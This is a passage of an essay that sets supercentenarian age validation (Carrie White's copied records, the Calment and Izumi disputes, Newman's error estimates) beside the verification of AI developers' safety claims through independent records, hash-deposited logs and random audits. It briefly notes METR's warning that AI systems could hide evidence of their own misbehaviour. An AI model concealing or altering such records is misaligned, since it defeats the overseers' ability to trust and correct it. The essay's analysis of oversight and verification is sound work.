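The 95% threshold in the calculation above reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Let *F* be the harm from believing a false claim and *R* the harm from rejecting a true one. A claim is worth believing when the odds that it is true are greater than *F* ÷ *R*. A threshold of 95%, or 19 to 1, is therefore right if wrongly believing is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting. In general, the likelihood ratio must be at least *F* ÷ *R*, divided by the prior odds.

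With ages, *F* and *R* vary little from case to case, so nearly all of the difference in burden comes from the prior. With AI they vary enormously. Some mathematicians lose a few months if they believe a false proof, but people could die if a government believes a false assurance that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. Suppose an assessor thinks each claim is as likely to be true as false, and puts *F* ÷ *R* at 5 for the proof and 1,000 for the assurance (both numbers are invented). The evidence must then favour the proof by 5 to 1 and the assurance by 1,000 to 1, although the two claims started out equally likely.

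In AI, the harm a mistaken verdict would cause is a better basis for the burden of proof than the claim's prior odds, because that harm changes more slowly than models' abilities do. An assessor can tell that a claim about pathogens is serious without knowing how good this month's models are. The evidence required still depends on the prior, though, so two assessors whose prior odds differ by a factor of ten will also differ by a factor of ten on how strong the evidence must be. For the gravest claims, it seems sensible to use the least favourable prior that a reasonable person could defend. For ordinary claims, the disagreement may not matter much.

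It matters who estimates the harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. The developer loses time and sales when outsiders reject a true claim, but much of the harm from believing a false one falls on other people. A developer that sets its own burden of proof therefore has good reason to set it too low.

Some claims may also require stronger evidence than any existing test can provide. The GRG can leave a claim pending for years, and the only consequence for the claimant is being left off a list. But if a developer's claim that a model is safe to release remains unproven, someone still has to decide whether to release it.

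## Independent records and copies of a single record

Carrie White was probably 102 when she died in a Florida nursing home in February 1991, but the Los Angeles Times' *Carrie White, 116; Listed as World's Oldest Person* gave the age that Guinness had accepted. Her records were more consistent than those of many real supercentenarians. Her ages in the 1920, 1930, 1940, 1945 and 1950 censuses all fit a birth in 1874 to within about a year, and her Social Security file and Florida's death index also gave 1874.

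### One entry at an asylum

White had spent 75 years in Florida State Hospital, an asylum in Chattahoochee. Her husband John, a blacksmith, committed her on 19 November 1909 with what the hospital called post-typhoid psychosis and never came back for her. According to newspapers, she was then 35 years and one day old. She left in 1984, when the state was moving elderly patients out of its hospitals, and within a few years reporters were coming to her birthday parties. Guinness transferred the title of world's oldest person from Jeanne Calment to White in 1988 or 1989 (sources differ).

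Young (2010) points out in *Age 115 or more in the United States* that the hospital gave the census takers her age from its existing records, so they did not learn it independently. Her 1966 Social Security application describes her as a patient there, gives 1874 as her year of birth and lists her parents as unknown. Records like these, which agree only because they derive from one earlier record, are common-source records. They could be produced without anyone lying. A woman of 35 in an asylum had nothing to gain by exaggerating her age, and Young notes that people who do so for money usually start after 50.

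The Social Security Administration, the American pensions agency, happened to be studying claims that people had died at 110 or older. Its researchers knew the names of White's parents, John and Sallie Joyner, and found the couple in the 1900 census, in the part of Florida where White was supposed to have grown up. The couple had a daughter Carrie living with them, aged 11 and born in August 1888. They had married 12 years before the census, which is consistent with her age. If this was the same Carrie, she was 21 when her husband committed her.

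Guinness withdrew its support for the record in 2012. The biologist Saul Newman (2018) writes in *Plane inclinations*, a critique of research on death rates at extreme ages, that the record survived 24 years of worldwide scrutiny. He blames one hospital worker's mistake, which others copied into every later document.

The 1880 census lists a second Carrie Joyner, aged seven, in another Florida county, and Lindberg writes that researchers had linked her to White by mistake. Young, however, says that nobody used any record from White's first 20 years to validate her age. LongeviQuest has since traced the second Joyner to Brooklyn, where she died in 1955 as Carrie Sissons. If Lindberg is right, the validators linked White to another person's record as well as trusting copies.

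Young did not treat the 1900 match as certain because he did not know the names of any of White's siblings. LongeviQuest's later research identified a sister, Marie Harden. A Florida newspaper had named her in 1990, when it reported that a search for White's relatives, including her, had failed. The Joyners' entry in the 1910 census includes a Marie, aged eight, who married Nat Harden in 1921 and outlived White by about four years. It would be a remarkable coincidence if another family had the right parents as well as a Carrie and a Marie who became Marie Harden.

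The wrong date is harder to explain. The census puts Carrie's birth in August, while White's papers give 18 November. Young thinks the hospital invented the whole date. 18 November was the day before her admission, and a clerk might plausibly have written that for a patient who could not answer. But nobody has explained the year, and it would be odd for a clerk to mistake a woman of 21 for 35. Neither Young nor LongeviQuest cites the admission entry. The earliest record they cite for her age is the 1920 census, so the mistake could have entered the hospital's files at any time in her first decade there.

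### Recognising a copy

At least seven documents gave White's birth year as 1874, and only one, the 1900 entry, gave 1888. The documents giving 1874 all came from one source, so they counted as a single independent record, though anyone who counted them separately would have believed her claim. The 1900 entry was much more reliable, because her parents could hardly have mistaken a woman of 25 for a girl of 11.

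Shared mistakes are a good sign of copying. White died on 14 February 1991, and newspapers reported the death the next day, but LongeviQuest found that two Social Security records give the date as 4 February. Two clerks are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so the wrong date almost certainly came from a single source. If both records had given the right date, a checker could not have told from the date whether they were independent.

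Records that don't state the claimant's age are also useful, because nobody can copy a wrong age into them. Sarah Knauss of Pennsylvania, who died in December 1999 at a validated age of 119, is missing from her family's entry in the June 1880 census, which fits her stated birth that September. Young also found that Knauss's mother had sons in July 1884 and November 1885, and that Knauss married in August 1901. If she had been younger than those brothers, she would have been at most 15 when she married. She was therefore very probably older than both and lived to at least 116, even if every statement of her age was wrong.

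Sometimes the common source is the office that issues the papers, as when Bolivia issued false papers for a man of 106, a case Coles described to Smithsonian magazine. More papers would hardly strengthen such a claim, because a government with a false date of birth on file can issue an identity card, a passport and a pension book that all repeat it. Preferring originals to copies does not help, because each of these is an original from the proper office.

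Sakhan Dosova of Kazakhstan, who supposedly turned 130 in March 2009, had a Soviet-era passport, a Kazakh identity card and an entry in a census taken late in her life. Young and colleagues point out that officials could have based any of these on another. Even an honest official might have had little evidence of her age. Luke Allnutt of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty explained that officials in remote parts of the steppe, many of whom did not speak Kazakh, often processed birth certificates in large batches every few years.

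Softpedia's *Woman to Celebrate 130th Birthday* mentions an earlier record, a 1926 census that gave her age as 47, which agrees exactly with her later papers. But the census taker probably got the age from her or her family, and if the birth date is right, her children's ages imply that she gave birth in her sixties. The entry, if it is hers, may show only that the wrong birth date was already in use by 1926.

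### What copies do to the odds

For Americans who had apparently died at 115 or older, the prior odds that the claim was true were 5 to 267. Suppose such a claimant has three documents, each favouring truth by 10 to 1 (an invented figure). If the documents are independent, their ratios multiply to 1,000 to 1, and the final odds are 5,000 to 267, a probability of about 95%.

If all three are copies of one record, together they favour truth by only 10 to 1. The final odds are 50 to 267, a probability of about 16%, and the result would be the same with thirty copies.

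A checker often can't be sure whether three documents are independent. Suppose every true claimant has all three, and a false claimant has a one-in-ten chance of having each. Suppose also that the documents all come from one source with probability *c*, and are otherwise independent. A false claimant then has all three with probability 0.001 × (1 − *c*) + 0.1 × *c*. The combined likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this probability.

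| Chance that all three have one source | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 92 | 63% |
| 50% | 20 | 27% |
| 100% | 10 | 16% |

Even a 10% chance that records share a source greatly weakens the evidence they provide together. A checker who holds three copies should therefore look for one record with a separate origin instead of collecting more copies. If that record also favours the claim by 10 to 1, it raises the probability that the claim is true from 16% to 65%.

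### Sorting a developer's documents

A reader checking an AI developer's safety claim can easily find several documents that support it. Anthropic's 2026 publications and outside reports about the company include most of the usual kinds of document.

In a risk report, a developer argues that its systems pose an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic published one in February 2026 that covers several kinds of catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

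A securities filing has more legal weight. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October before offering shares to the public, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amended version added text on AI safety. American investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, which is a good reason to think the company's managers believe what they wrote. But lawyers will normally check statements about safety against the company's own files.

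Outside reports can also depend on those files. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used performance data, computing and staffing figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the assessment's finding to "an independent monitoring group". METR is independent of Anthropic, but most of the data came from Anthropic.

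| Document | Usual source of its safety evidence | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's own tests | Details that outsiders can try to reproduce |
| Risk report | The developer's tests, monitoring and staff surveys | An argument that outsiders can criticise |
| Securities filing | The developer's internal records | A legal penalty for misleading investors |
| Press statement | One of the documents above | Very little |
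| Outside report on company data | Records that the developer shares | A second reading, and sometimes interviews |

A second reading can catch mistakes made between the data and the conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. Someone with only the public version could not have noticed the difference. But if Anthropic's underlying figures had been wrong, METR's reading would probably have been wrong too. Similarly, a second researcher could have rechecked all of Carrie White's census entries and still concluded that she was 116.

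### Records that start elsewhere

The most direct alternative is for an assessor to test the model and keep its own results. METR's *Updates* page lists tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access to models. Such tests can confirm what a model did on the assessor's tasks, but not what it did for customers. They can also have a linkage problem, because an assessor who reaches a model through the developer's servers has to trust the developer about which model is answering. If the developer gives two assessors the wrong version, their results will agree but describe the wrong model.

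Anthropic's filing lists computing contracts worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). These suppliers should hold their own matching invoices and usage records, which could help test METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. A cloud company's bill shows how many chips a developer rented and for how long, but not normally what ran on them, so it might not separate training a new model from answering customers' questions. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic, so they aren't disinterested.

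Business customers can keep a copy of every request they send and every answer they get. One customer's log can refute a claim that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, but it can't establish how often the model does so across all customers, since each customer sees only its own traffic and uses the model in its own way.

People harmed by an AI system may also have evidence that the developer never handled. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company's access logs can show when it happened and what the agent took, but they may not show whose agent it was. Near misses are harder to verify independently, because an attempt that the developer stopped in time may leave no trace outside the developer's systems.

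Staff testimony can reveal things that nobody wrote down, or records that the developer has not disclosed. Its independence depends on how the witness learned the information. An engineer who watched a safeguard fail is a separate source, but twenty employees who read the number of failures on the same internal dashboard are one source. An interviewer should ask each of them where they got the number before treating their agreement as confirmation.

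### Depositing a hash

For many safety record claims, the developer's own log will still be the only complete record, so it matters whether anyone could have changed it, including the developer and its AI systems. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

A developer can make later changes to a file detectable with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

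The procedure could work like this:

1. At the end of each day, the developer closes that day's log, such as a list of all requests to a model and what its safeguards did about them.
2. It adds a long random number to the file. Otherwise an outsider might discover the contents of a short log by hashing likely versions until one matched.
3. It computes the hash and sends it the same day to a third party, such as a regulator or a university. The log itself stays with the developer.
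4. The third party publishes the hash with the time it arrived, and accepts only one hash per day for each log.
5. When an assessor later asks for the log, the developer hands over the file, including the random number.
6. The assessor computes the file's hash and compares it with the published one.

If the two match, the file is identical to the one the developer had on the day of the deposit. If they differ, somebody has changed the file or handed over a different one. A mismatch does not show what changed or why, and even an innocent conversion to a new file format would cause one.

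The developer can prove that an entry was in the log without showing the assessor the whole log. It can hash each entry separately, with its own random number, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left to deposit. To prove later that an entry was among a million in the log, it gives the assessor that entry and about 20 hashes.

A dishonest developer that holds the only copy of its log can wait until an incident becomes public and then edit the log. If it has to deposit a copy of each entry with an outside party when the entry is made, it must falsify the entry then, usually before it knows which entries will matter. Age validators prefer early records partly because those records were usually made before anyone knew that the person's age would matter.

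But a matching hash does not prove that the log was true. If Florida State Hospital had deposited a hash of its admissions book in 1909, researchers with the book could now check whether White's wrong age was in it from the start, but they would still need the 1900 census to learn that the age was wrong.

A matching hash does not prove that the log was complete, because the developer can leave out entries before computing the hash or never record certain events. The limit of one hash a day prevents the developer from depositing hashes of both an honest log and a flattering one and later producing whichever log it prefers. It could still claim to have lost the file, and the hash would then prove almost nothing about the file's contents.

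An assessor can look for omissions by collecting requests from customers' logs and checking that each one appears in the developer's. If the developer had dropped 1% of entries at random, a random sample of 300 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a developer trying to hide something would choose which entries to drop, and a customer who had used the model to commit a crime would be unlikely to hand over its logs.

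## Errors in the validated list and how they are withdrawn

Carrie White held her record for 24 years on the basis of copied papers, and the GRG was among the bodies that had accepted her age. Premise 1, that the group's procedure makes extraordinary ages trustworthy, depends on how common such cases are. The biologist Saul Newman thinks they are very common. He has argued this in papers since 2018, in a preprint first posted in 2019 and repeatedly revised, and most recently in *Morbid*, his 2026 book from MIT Press.

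### Newman's figures

In 2018 Newman wrote that 8% of supercentenarian cases in the GRG's data had turned out to be errors, and cited the group's website. He did not say whether this included claims that the group had investigated but never accepted. If it did, the error rate among accepted claims could be below 8%. The rate could also be above 8%, because the figure leaves out undiscovered errors.

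Newman's preprint gives a much larger figure. American states introduced birth certificates at different times, and Newman compared the numbers of supercentenarians born before and after the change. *Are supercentenarians mostly superfrauds?* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, quotes his result that the introduction of certificates was associated with a 69–82% fall in supercentenarian records. *Red zones* (Echeverry-Raad and Sturmberg, 2025), an essay supporting Newman's view, puts the fall at 80%. Newman's interpretation is that most of the earlier supercentenarians were younger than their documents showed, and that certificates made such errors harder to make.

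Robert Young objected in the comments under the blog post that the GRG had a backlog of recent cases and a lot of unpublished data, so people born later were bound to look scarce. Newman replied that he had repeated the analysis without deaths after 2010, and again without deaths after 2000, and got much the same result. He had also adjusted for population at the time of birth. These are good answers to the complaint about the backlog, but people born after registration began have also had less time to reach 110. Nobody born in 1895 could have died at that age before 2005, so leaving out recent deaths does not by itself make the two groups comparable.

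The ages at which validated Americans died offer a rough check that does not depend on birth certificates. Suppose that three-quarters of the Americans the GRG accepted at 110 had really been about 90. Roughly a fifth of these false cases would have died each year, compared with half of the real supercentenarians, so the false cases would have added many deaths at the highest recorded ages. Young's count from the US death index has 219 validated deaths at 110–111. On these assumptions it should have about 55 at 114–115, but it has 16. Validators ask for more evidence at higher ages, which may have removed some false cases there, but it is still hard to believe that most validated Americans were really in their nineties. Errors of ten years would be harder to detect this way, and errors of two or three years would be nearly impossible to detect.

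Newman also points to missing birth records. Dan Buettner's *Blue Zones*, a fact sheet that disputes Newman's work, attributes to him the claim that about 6% of supercentenarians have original birth certificates and 74% have no reported birth document. Buettner built his reputation and a business on "blue zones", regions where unusually many people are supposed to reach 100. The percentages describe the evidence for the ages rather than the number of errors. A census entry from early childhood can substitute well for a birth certificate, and since the GRG rarely publishes its documents, "no reported document" may often mean that the group has one on file.

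Newman also found that supercentenarians' birthdays fall too often on days of the month divisible by five, which make up about 19% of an ordinary year (71 of 365 days). The excess suggests that people invented some of the dates, since people tend to choose round numbers when they make one up. That is a good reason to recheck those entries, but a clerk can invent the day and still have the right year.

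### Government lists and validated lists

Some of Newman's most striking numbers come from government records that the GRG never validated. La Vie Zine's *Living past 100* (2026), an article about *Morbid*, reports his account of a Japanese audit that followed the discovery of Sogen Kato's body. The audit found 234,354 people on family registers who would have been at least 100 and whose whereabouts nobody could confirm. Newman says they made up more than 82% of recorded centenarians. Other researchers say that he misread the audit and that only 600 people were missing. Newman also reports that Greece lost at least 72% of its recorded centenarians after the 2011 census, when officials were investigating pension fraud.

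Young answered that many of the missing Japanese had disappeared in the Second World War, and that Kato was never in the GRG's database. He added that more than 95% of the group's cases have photographs showing the person alive. Asking for a recent photograph would usually expose an unreported death, so this is a fair answer to that concern, but it doesn't address wrong birth dates.

Newman's critics also tend to defend a different list from the GRG's. Austad and Pes (2025), in *The validity of Blue Zones demography*, argue that cross-checking several independent documents usually eliminates fraud, honest mistakes and identity switches. In Dan Buettner's *The Science Behind Blue Zones*, an open letter, demographers add that they checked the birth and death dates of each centenarian's siblings. According to 虎嗅网's *剑桥高级研究员：现在的长寿研究，通通都是垃圾* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Newman, an Austrian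 team checked records on site in Sardinia and found no errors. An on-site check is better evidence than a description of the method. But *Supplementary Note 3*, written in defence of the blue zones, says that they have had few if any supercentenarians, so even a perfect result in Sardinia would be weak evidence about the GRG's list.

Buettner calls the GRG's data only "partially validated" and prefers the International Database on Longevity, which academic demographers set up. The two may differ less in reliability than he suggests. In 2019 both still listed Lucy Hannah, although other researchers had already disputed the claim that she reached 117.

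*Life lessons from the blue zones* reports that no journal had published Newman's preprint by early 2025. His statistics are a good reason to recheck the list, but they do not establish what share of it is wrong.

### Errors that leave no trace

Newman also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on these figures. He told WBHM's *Alive on paper but dead in reality* that there is no physical test of a person's age, so if all of someone's papers are wrong in the same way, nothing contradicts them. Demographers tend to reply that such errors are rare. Newman usually responds by asking how they know that undetectable errors are rare, as quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Broad Prevalence of Bad Epidemiological Data for Exceptional Human Life Expectancy* (2026).

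Even rare errors can become common among the very old, because people with overstated ages tend to outlive others with the same recorded age. If *e* is the share of people whose recorded ages are ten years too high, and *s* is the share of 100-year-olds who live to 110, the ratio of false to true ages among people recorded as 110 is about *e* to *s*.

Wachter (2018), in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*, used this reasoning against Newman. Wachter considered error rates (*e*) of 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 800, though Newman had also simulated much rarer errors. Newman had assumed that death rates keep rising steeply with age, which makes *s* only 0.000064. The middle column below uses that value, and the last column assumes instead that half of the survivors die each year from age 100.

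| Ages overstated by ten years | False share at 110, death rates rising steeply | False share at 110, half dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 in 800 | 95% | 56% |

Wachter thought such high error rates were absurd for his own data from Italy. Researchers had collected birth records for everyone over 110 in the dataset. Italian officials entered births in order in bound volumes, one for each year in each municipality, so a clerk could hardly have put a baby in the wrong decade.

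That is a strong reply about clerical errors, but a register proves only that somebody was born. Newman imagines a room of 100 Italian supercentenarians with genuine papers. One of them leaves, and a younger sibling takes over the papers. Newman asks how anyone could tell from the documents. Young replied that demographers already had methods for this and pointed to Damiana Sette, the Sardinian whose details a clerk had replaced with her dead sister's. He added that a room with one impostor in 100 is still 99% accurate. But Newman chose one impostor for simplicity, and nobody had measured the actual proportion. Sette's case was also easier, because her sister's death was on record and nobody had tried to hide the mistake. If a family deliberately reported one relative's death as another's, the records could all agree.

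### The Calment dispute

*Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997* (Zak, 2019) argues that the most famous case was an identity switch between mother and daughter. According to the official records, Calment's daughter Yvonne died in Arles on 19 January 1934, her 36th birthday. Zak thinks that the dead woman was Jeanne, then 58, and that Yvonne lived under her mother's name until her own death in 1997, at 99. He considers avoiding inheritance tax the most likely motive. Jeanne's father had died in 1931 and left property, and the top rate for children had risen from 5% in 1901 to 35% by the mid-1930s.

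Much of Zak's evidence comes from interviews that Calment gave after she was 110. She said that a maid called Marthe Touchon used to walk her to school. This was probably Marthe Fousson, whom the family had employed. Fousson was ten years younger than Jeanne but could well have walked Yvonne to school. Calment also remembered a woman teaching her the piano at seven. This was probably Césarie Gachon, who was 14 when Jeanne was seven and 37 when Yvonne was. Zak concedes that no single item is decisive but argues that together they are compelling. However, he was looking for slips in long conversations with a very old woman who had trouble speaking precisely. A fair test would also count the answers that Jeanne was more likely to give than Yvonne.

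He also calculated how unlikely a life of 122 years was. If half of all supercentenarians die each year, the chance that at least one of *N* survives *t* years past 110 is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.5^*t*)^*N*

The International Database on Longevity had 80 people born before 1876, and Zak's formula gives a 1.4% chance that at least one of them would live 12.45 years past 110, as Calment did. Zak adds that nobody lived that long in a simulation that started with 5,000 people, more than anyone had validated worldwide. But his formula gives a 59% chance that somebody in a group of that size would. The probability depends heavily on which group Calment is counted in, and Zak used a small one to get 1.4%.

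Jean-Marie Robine, one of the original validators, and his colleagues replied later that year in *The real facts supporting Jeanne Calment as the oldest ever human*. They reviewed the original validation, added documents, and offered their own probability model. According to *Jeanne Calment the oldest woman* (2019), a statement from Inserm, the French institute where Robine works, the model's main result is that one in every 10 million centenarians could reach 123. That makes Calment's age very unusual but possible.

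The new documents matter more than the model. The Irish Times' *French woman set to be rehabilitated as world's oldest person* reports that Yvonne was treated for a lung illness at Leysin in Switzerland from 1931 to 1934, and that the army gave her husband, Joseph Billot, five years' leave to look after her. This would explain her absence from the 1931 census, which Zak had read as a possible sign of a plot. He had suggested that the patient in the sanatorium was Jeanne, but then Billot would have had to pass off his mother-in-law as his wife to get the leave, well before there was a death to misreport.

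Zak and Philip Gibbs answered in 2020 with a Bayesian assessment. This is the right kind of calculation because it compares the probabilities of two unlikely events, a real 122-year-old and a successful identity switch. Suppose that a real 122-year-old had a 1.4% chance of turning up, as Zak calculated, and that a false one had a 0.1% chance of turning up and passing validation. Before anyone considered the rest of the evidence, Calment's age would be 14 times as likely to be true as false. If the chance of a false one were 10% instead, her age would be about seven times as likely to be false as true. The 0.1% and 10% figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

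Both sides agree that Calment had her family papers and photographs destroyed. Zak says the archives of Arles had asked for them, and that she was in a nursing home and relied on a relative of Billot's, who was also her heir. Robine and his fellow validator Michel Allard found the destruction "a bit surprising" but not unusual for someone with no close family left. An honest woman might well burn her letters, so it is only weak evidence of a switch, but it badly damaged the inquiry. Public records could not settle the matter, because a planned switch would have left them consistent. Labelled photographs, letters and handwriting from before and after 1934 might have shown which woman survived, but Calment was free to destroy them all.

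A DNA test could help show whether Yvonne took Jeanne Calment's place, using evidence that the woman herself could not control. Jeanne's husband was her double second cousin, so Yvonne should have inherited many more matching stretches of DNA from her two parents than Jeanne did from hers. The Connexion's *Blood test could clear-up 'oldest person' debate* reported that a French laboratory had a sample and that the British researcher Aubrey de Grey hoped to persuade it to allow a test. Distant relatives have refused to let the body be exhumed. In September 2026, *This is the oldest person in the world alive today* (Saunders, 2026) still listed Calment as the oldest person ever verified, though Fight Aging! had dismissed her age that June as "simply not real". The Leysin treatment and Billot's leave make a switch look unlikely, but a DNA test would be much better evidence than more argument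 about the interviews.

### How Izumi lost his record

The challenge to Shigechiyo Izumi's age went much further than the challenge to Calment's. According to Young and colleagues, Guinness accepted him as 113 in 1978, and he died in February 1986 as the oldest verified person ever, at 120. The next year, Japanese researchers concluded that he had probably been about 105 when he died, which would make him about 98 when Guinness accepted him.

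The birth record Guinness relied on was genuine, but it probably belonged to an older sibling. Further checks of its authenticity would not have exposed the error. Someone had to check whether it could belong to another member of the family.

Young and colleagues regard no validation as final, though a well-grounded refutation usually is. This is because a validation requires many statements to be true, while a refutation needs only one of them to be false. For example, the record must be authentic, the copy must be accurate, the sibling must have died, and the woman in the photograph must be the woman in the register. If there were ten such statements, each independently 99% certain, the validation would be only about 90% certain.

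But a refutation can also rest on a record linked to the wrong person. The marriage record that undermines Lucy Hannah's claim counts against her only if she and Lucille Brown were the same woman. Kamato Hongo of Japan was considered the world's oldest person in 2003, at 116, but Michel Poulain later found a likely administrative error in her date of birth. This finding casts doubt on her age but does not establish a different one. In such cases, a list's maintainers can withdraw the validation and mark the claim as unvalidated without declaring it false.

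The asymmetry also applies to AI, but its direction depends on what the developer claims. One confirmed leak refutes a claim that a safeguard has never failed, while a clean record so far doesn't rule out a later failure. If the claim is that a model can do something, a single properly witnessed success is enough to establish it for that version of the model, however often that version fails afterwards.

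### Measuring the error rate

Researchers found the errors in the cases of Izumi, White and Hannah partly because record holders attract attention. They have less reason to re-examine the case of a woman who died at 110 without holding a record. The number of withdrawals therefore depends on how thoroughly people recheck the list as well as on how many errors it contains.

An age may not be rechecked even when there is an obvious reason to do so. In 2016, when Adele Dunlap of New Jersey became the oldest American, a reporter asked how it felt to be 113. "I'm 104," she said. La Vie Zine describes how the newspaper accepted the GRG's figure anyway, and Newman uses the exchange in his book. Her word was weak evidence, since very old people get their ages wrong, but rechecking her file would have taken little effort.

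Italy's statistics office rechecks its living cases aged 105 and over every year, according to *Immune-Inflammatory Response in Lifespan*, a study of very old Sicilians. This should catch unreported deaths, but it is less likely to catch a wrong date of birth if the same office consults the same register each time. Zak has called for validators to avoid conflicts of interest and for "selective revalidation" of accepted supercentenarians to estimate how many are false. The selection should be random if the aim is to estimate a rate.

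If outsiders rechecked a random 60 of the 212 entries on the GRG's list of living supercentenarians and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the entries had errors that their methods could detect. If those methods caught only half of all errors, the limit for all errors would be about 10%. Neither limit would apply to the rest of the list if they rechecked the 60 most famous people instead of a random sample.

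Two teams that check the same entries separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose they recheck 200 entries, and one team finds 8 errors, the other finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team caught half of the errors the first team found, which suggests that it catches about half of all errors. Its 6 errors would then be about half of the total, which makes the total about 12. Together the teams found 10, so about 2 remain. This partly answers Newman's question about undetectable errors, but it works only if the teams tend to miss different errors. Two teams that read the same misleading census entries would miss the same errors.

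The same methods would suit a list of accepted AI claims, where they are needed more because most of the evidence is private. OpenAI withdrew three of its published October proofs within days, but a false claim about safeguards could stay on a list for years because nobody outside the company had seen the logs. Counting withdrawals would therefore make claims based on private evidence look more reliable than those based on published evidence.

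The list's keeper should therefore draw a random sample of accepted claims each year and give it to assessors who had no part in accepting them. People who accepted a claim have a reputation to protect and may repeat their mistakes. The keeper could also plant a few files it knows to be false, such as a test report with altered scores, and publish how many the assessors caught. Assessors should recheck every one of the most serious claims, because a sample would leave most of them unexamined.

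## Testing AI capability claims on the system itself

The GRG relies on documents because no accepted test of the body gives an exact age. The closest is the epigenetic clock, which estimates age from chemical marks on DNA that change over a lifetime. The best-known one, which Steve Horvath published in 2013, had a median error of 3.6 years, too large to tell a 110-year-old from a 107-year-old. The clocks also tend to underestimate age in the very old. In 2015 Horvath and colleagues found that centenarians' blood looked 8.6 years younger on average than their documented ages. From the clock alone, researchers can't tell whether long-lived people age slowly or some of them had overstated their ages.

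Assessors can test many AI abilities directly. If they doubt that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, they can give it one and watch. This creates a new record that the developer did not write, whereas age validators cannot create new records of when someone was born. How much such a test helps depends on the claim.

### Which claims a stranger can check

Suppose a stranger has a computer and some money but no special access to the developer. Capability claims then run roughly as follows, from the easiest to check to the hardest:

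1. **A machine-checked proof.** Anyone can download the file and run the checker.
2. **A score on a public model.** Anyone can repeat the test if the questions are public too, and can write similar questions if they are not.
3. **A score on an unreleased model.** A stranger can inspect whatever answers the developer publishes, and otherwise has to wait for the release.
4. **A claim that a model lacks an ability.** One success refutes it, but no number of failures quite confirms it.
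5. **A claim about productivity inside the company.** The tasks, the staff and the records all belong to the developer.

The order is only approximate, because outsiders can more easily refute a claim that a public model lacks an ability than an inflated score on a model they cannot use.

### A proof that anyone can run

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic soon published a refutation of its own. The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each. A setting of the switches meets a rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting meets every rule.

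Trying every setting takes up to 2^*n* attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that there is some constant *c* above zero for which every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent for OpenAI's algorithm as proportional to *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*). For large enough *n*, that exponent is smaller than *cn*, whatever *c* is, so the conjecture is false.

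Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the previous ones. Three of OpenAI's earlier manuscripts failed because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lean would have rejected any proof that depended on such an error. It also applies the same check regardless of who wrote the proof or what they stood to gain from it.

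Popular AI (2026) pointed out the next day, in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, that somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the announcement. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the printed theorem. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

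Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before the algorithm saves any effort. On every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, it tries all the possibilities, and no computer could store an input with 2^131071 or more. So the claim that AI refuted the hypothesis is true, but it does not mean that 3-SAT puzzles have become quicker to solve in practice.

Anthropic matched the two versions differently. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as stating that AI models wrote the Lean proof and also compared it with the printed one. The headline makes this sound worse than it is, since Lean checks the steps whoever writes them. But comparing the two proofs is a linkage problem, and a model doing that may well miss the same errors as another copy of itself.

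### How much the AI did

A proof can show that a result is true, but not how much of the work the AI did unaided, which is usually what matters for a capability claim. According to 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's paper states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human intervention. The public listing of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the text as primarily AI-generated and says that people understand "some parts" of it. Both statements may be accurate, but outsiders can't use Lean to check either of them.

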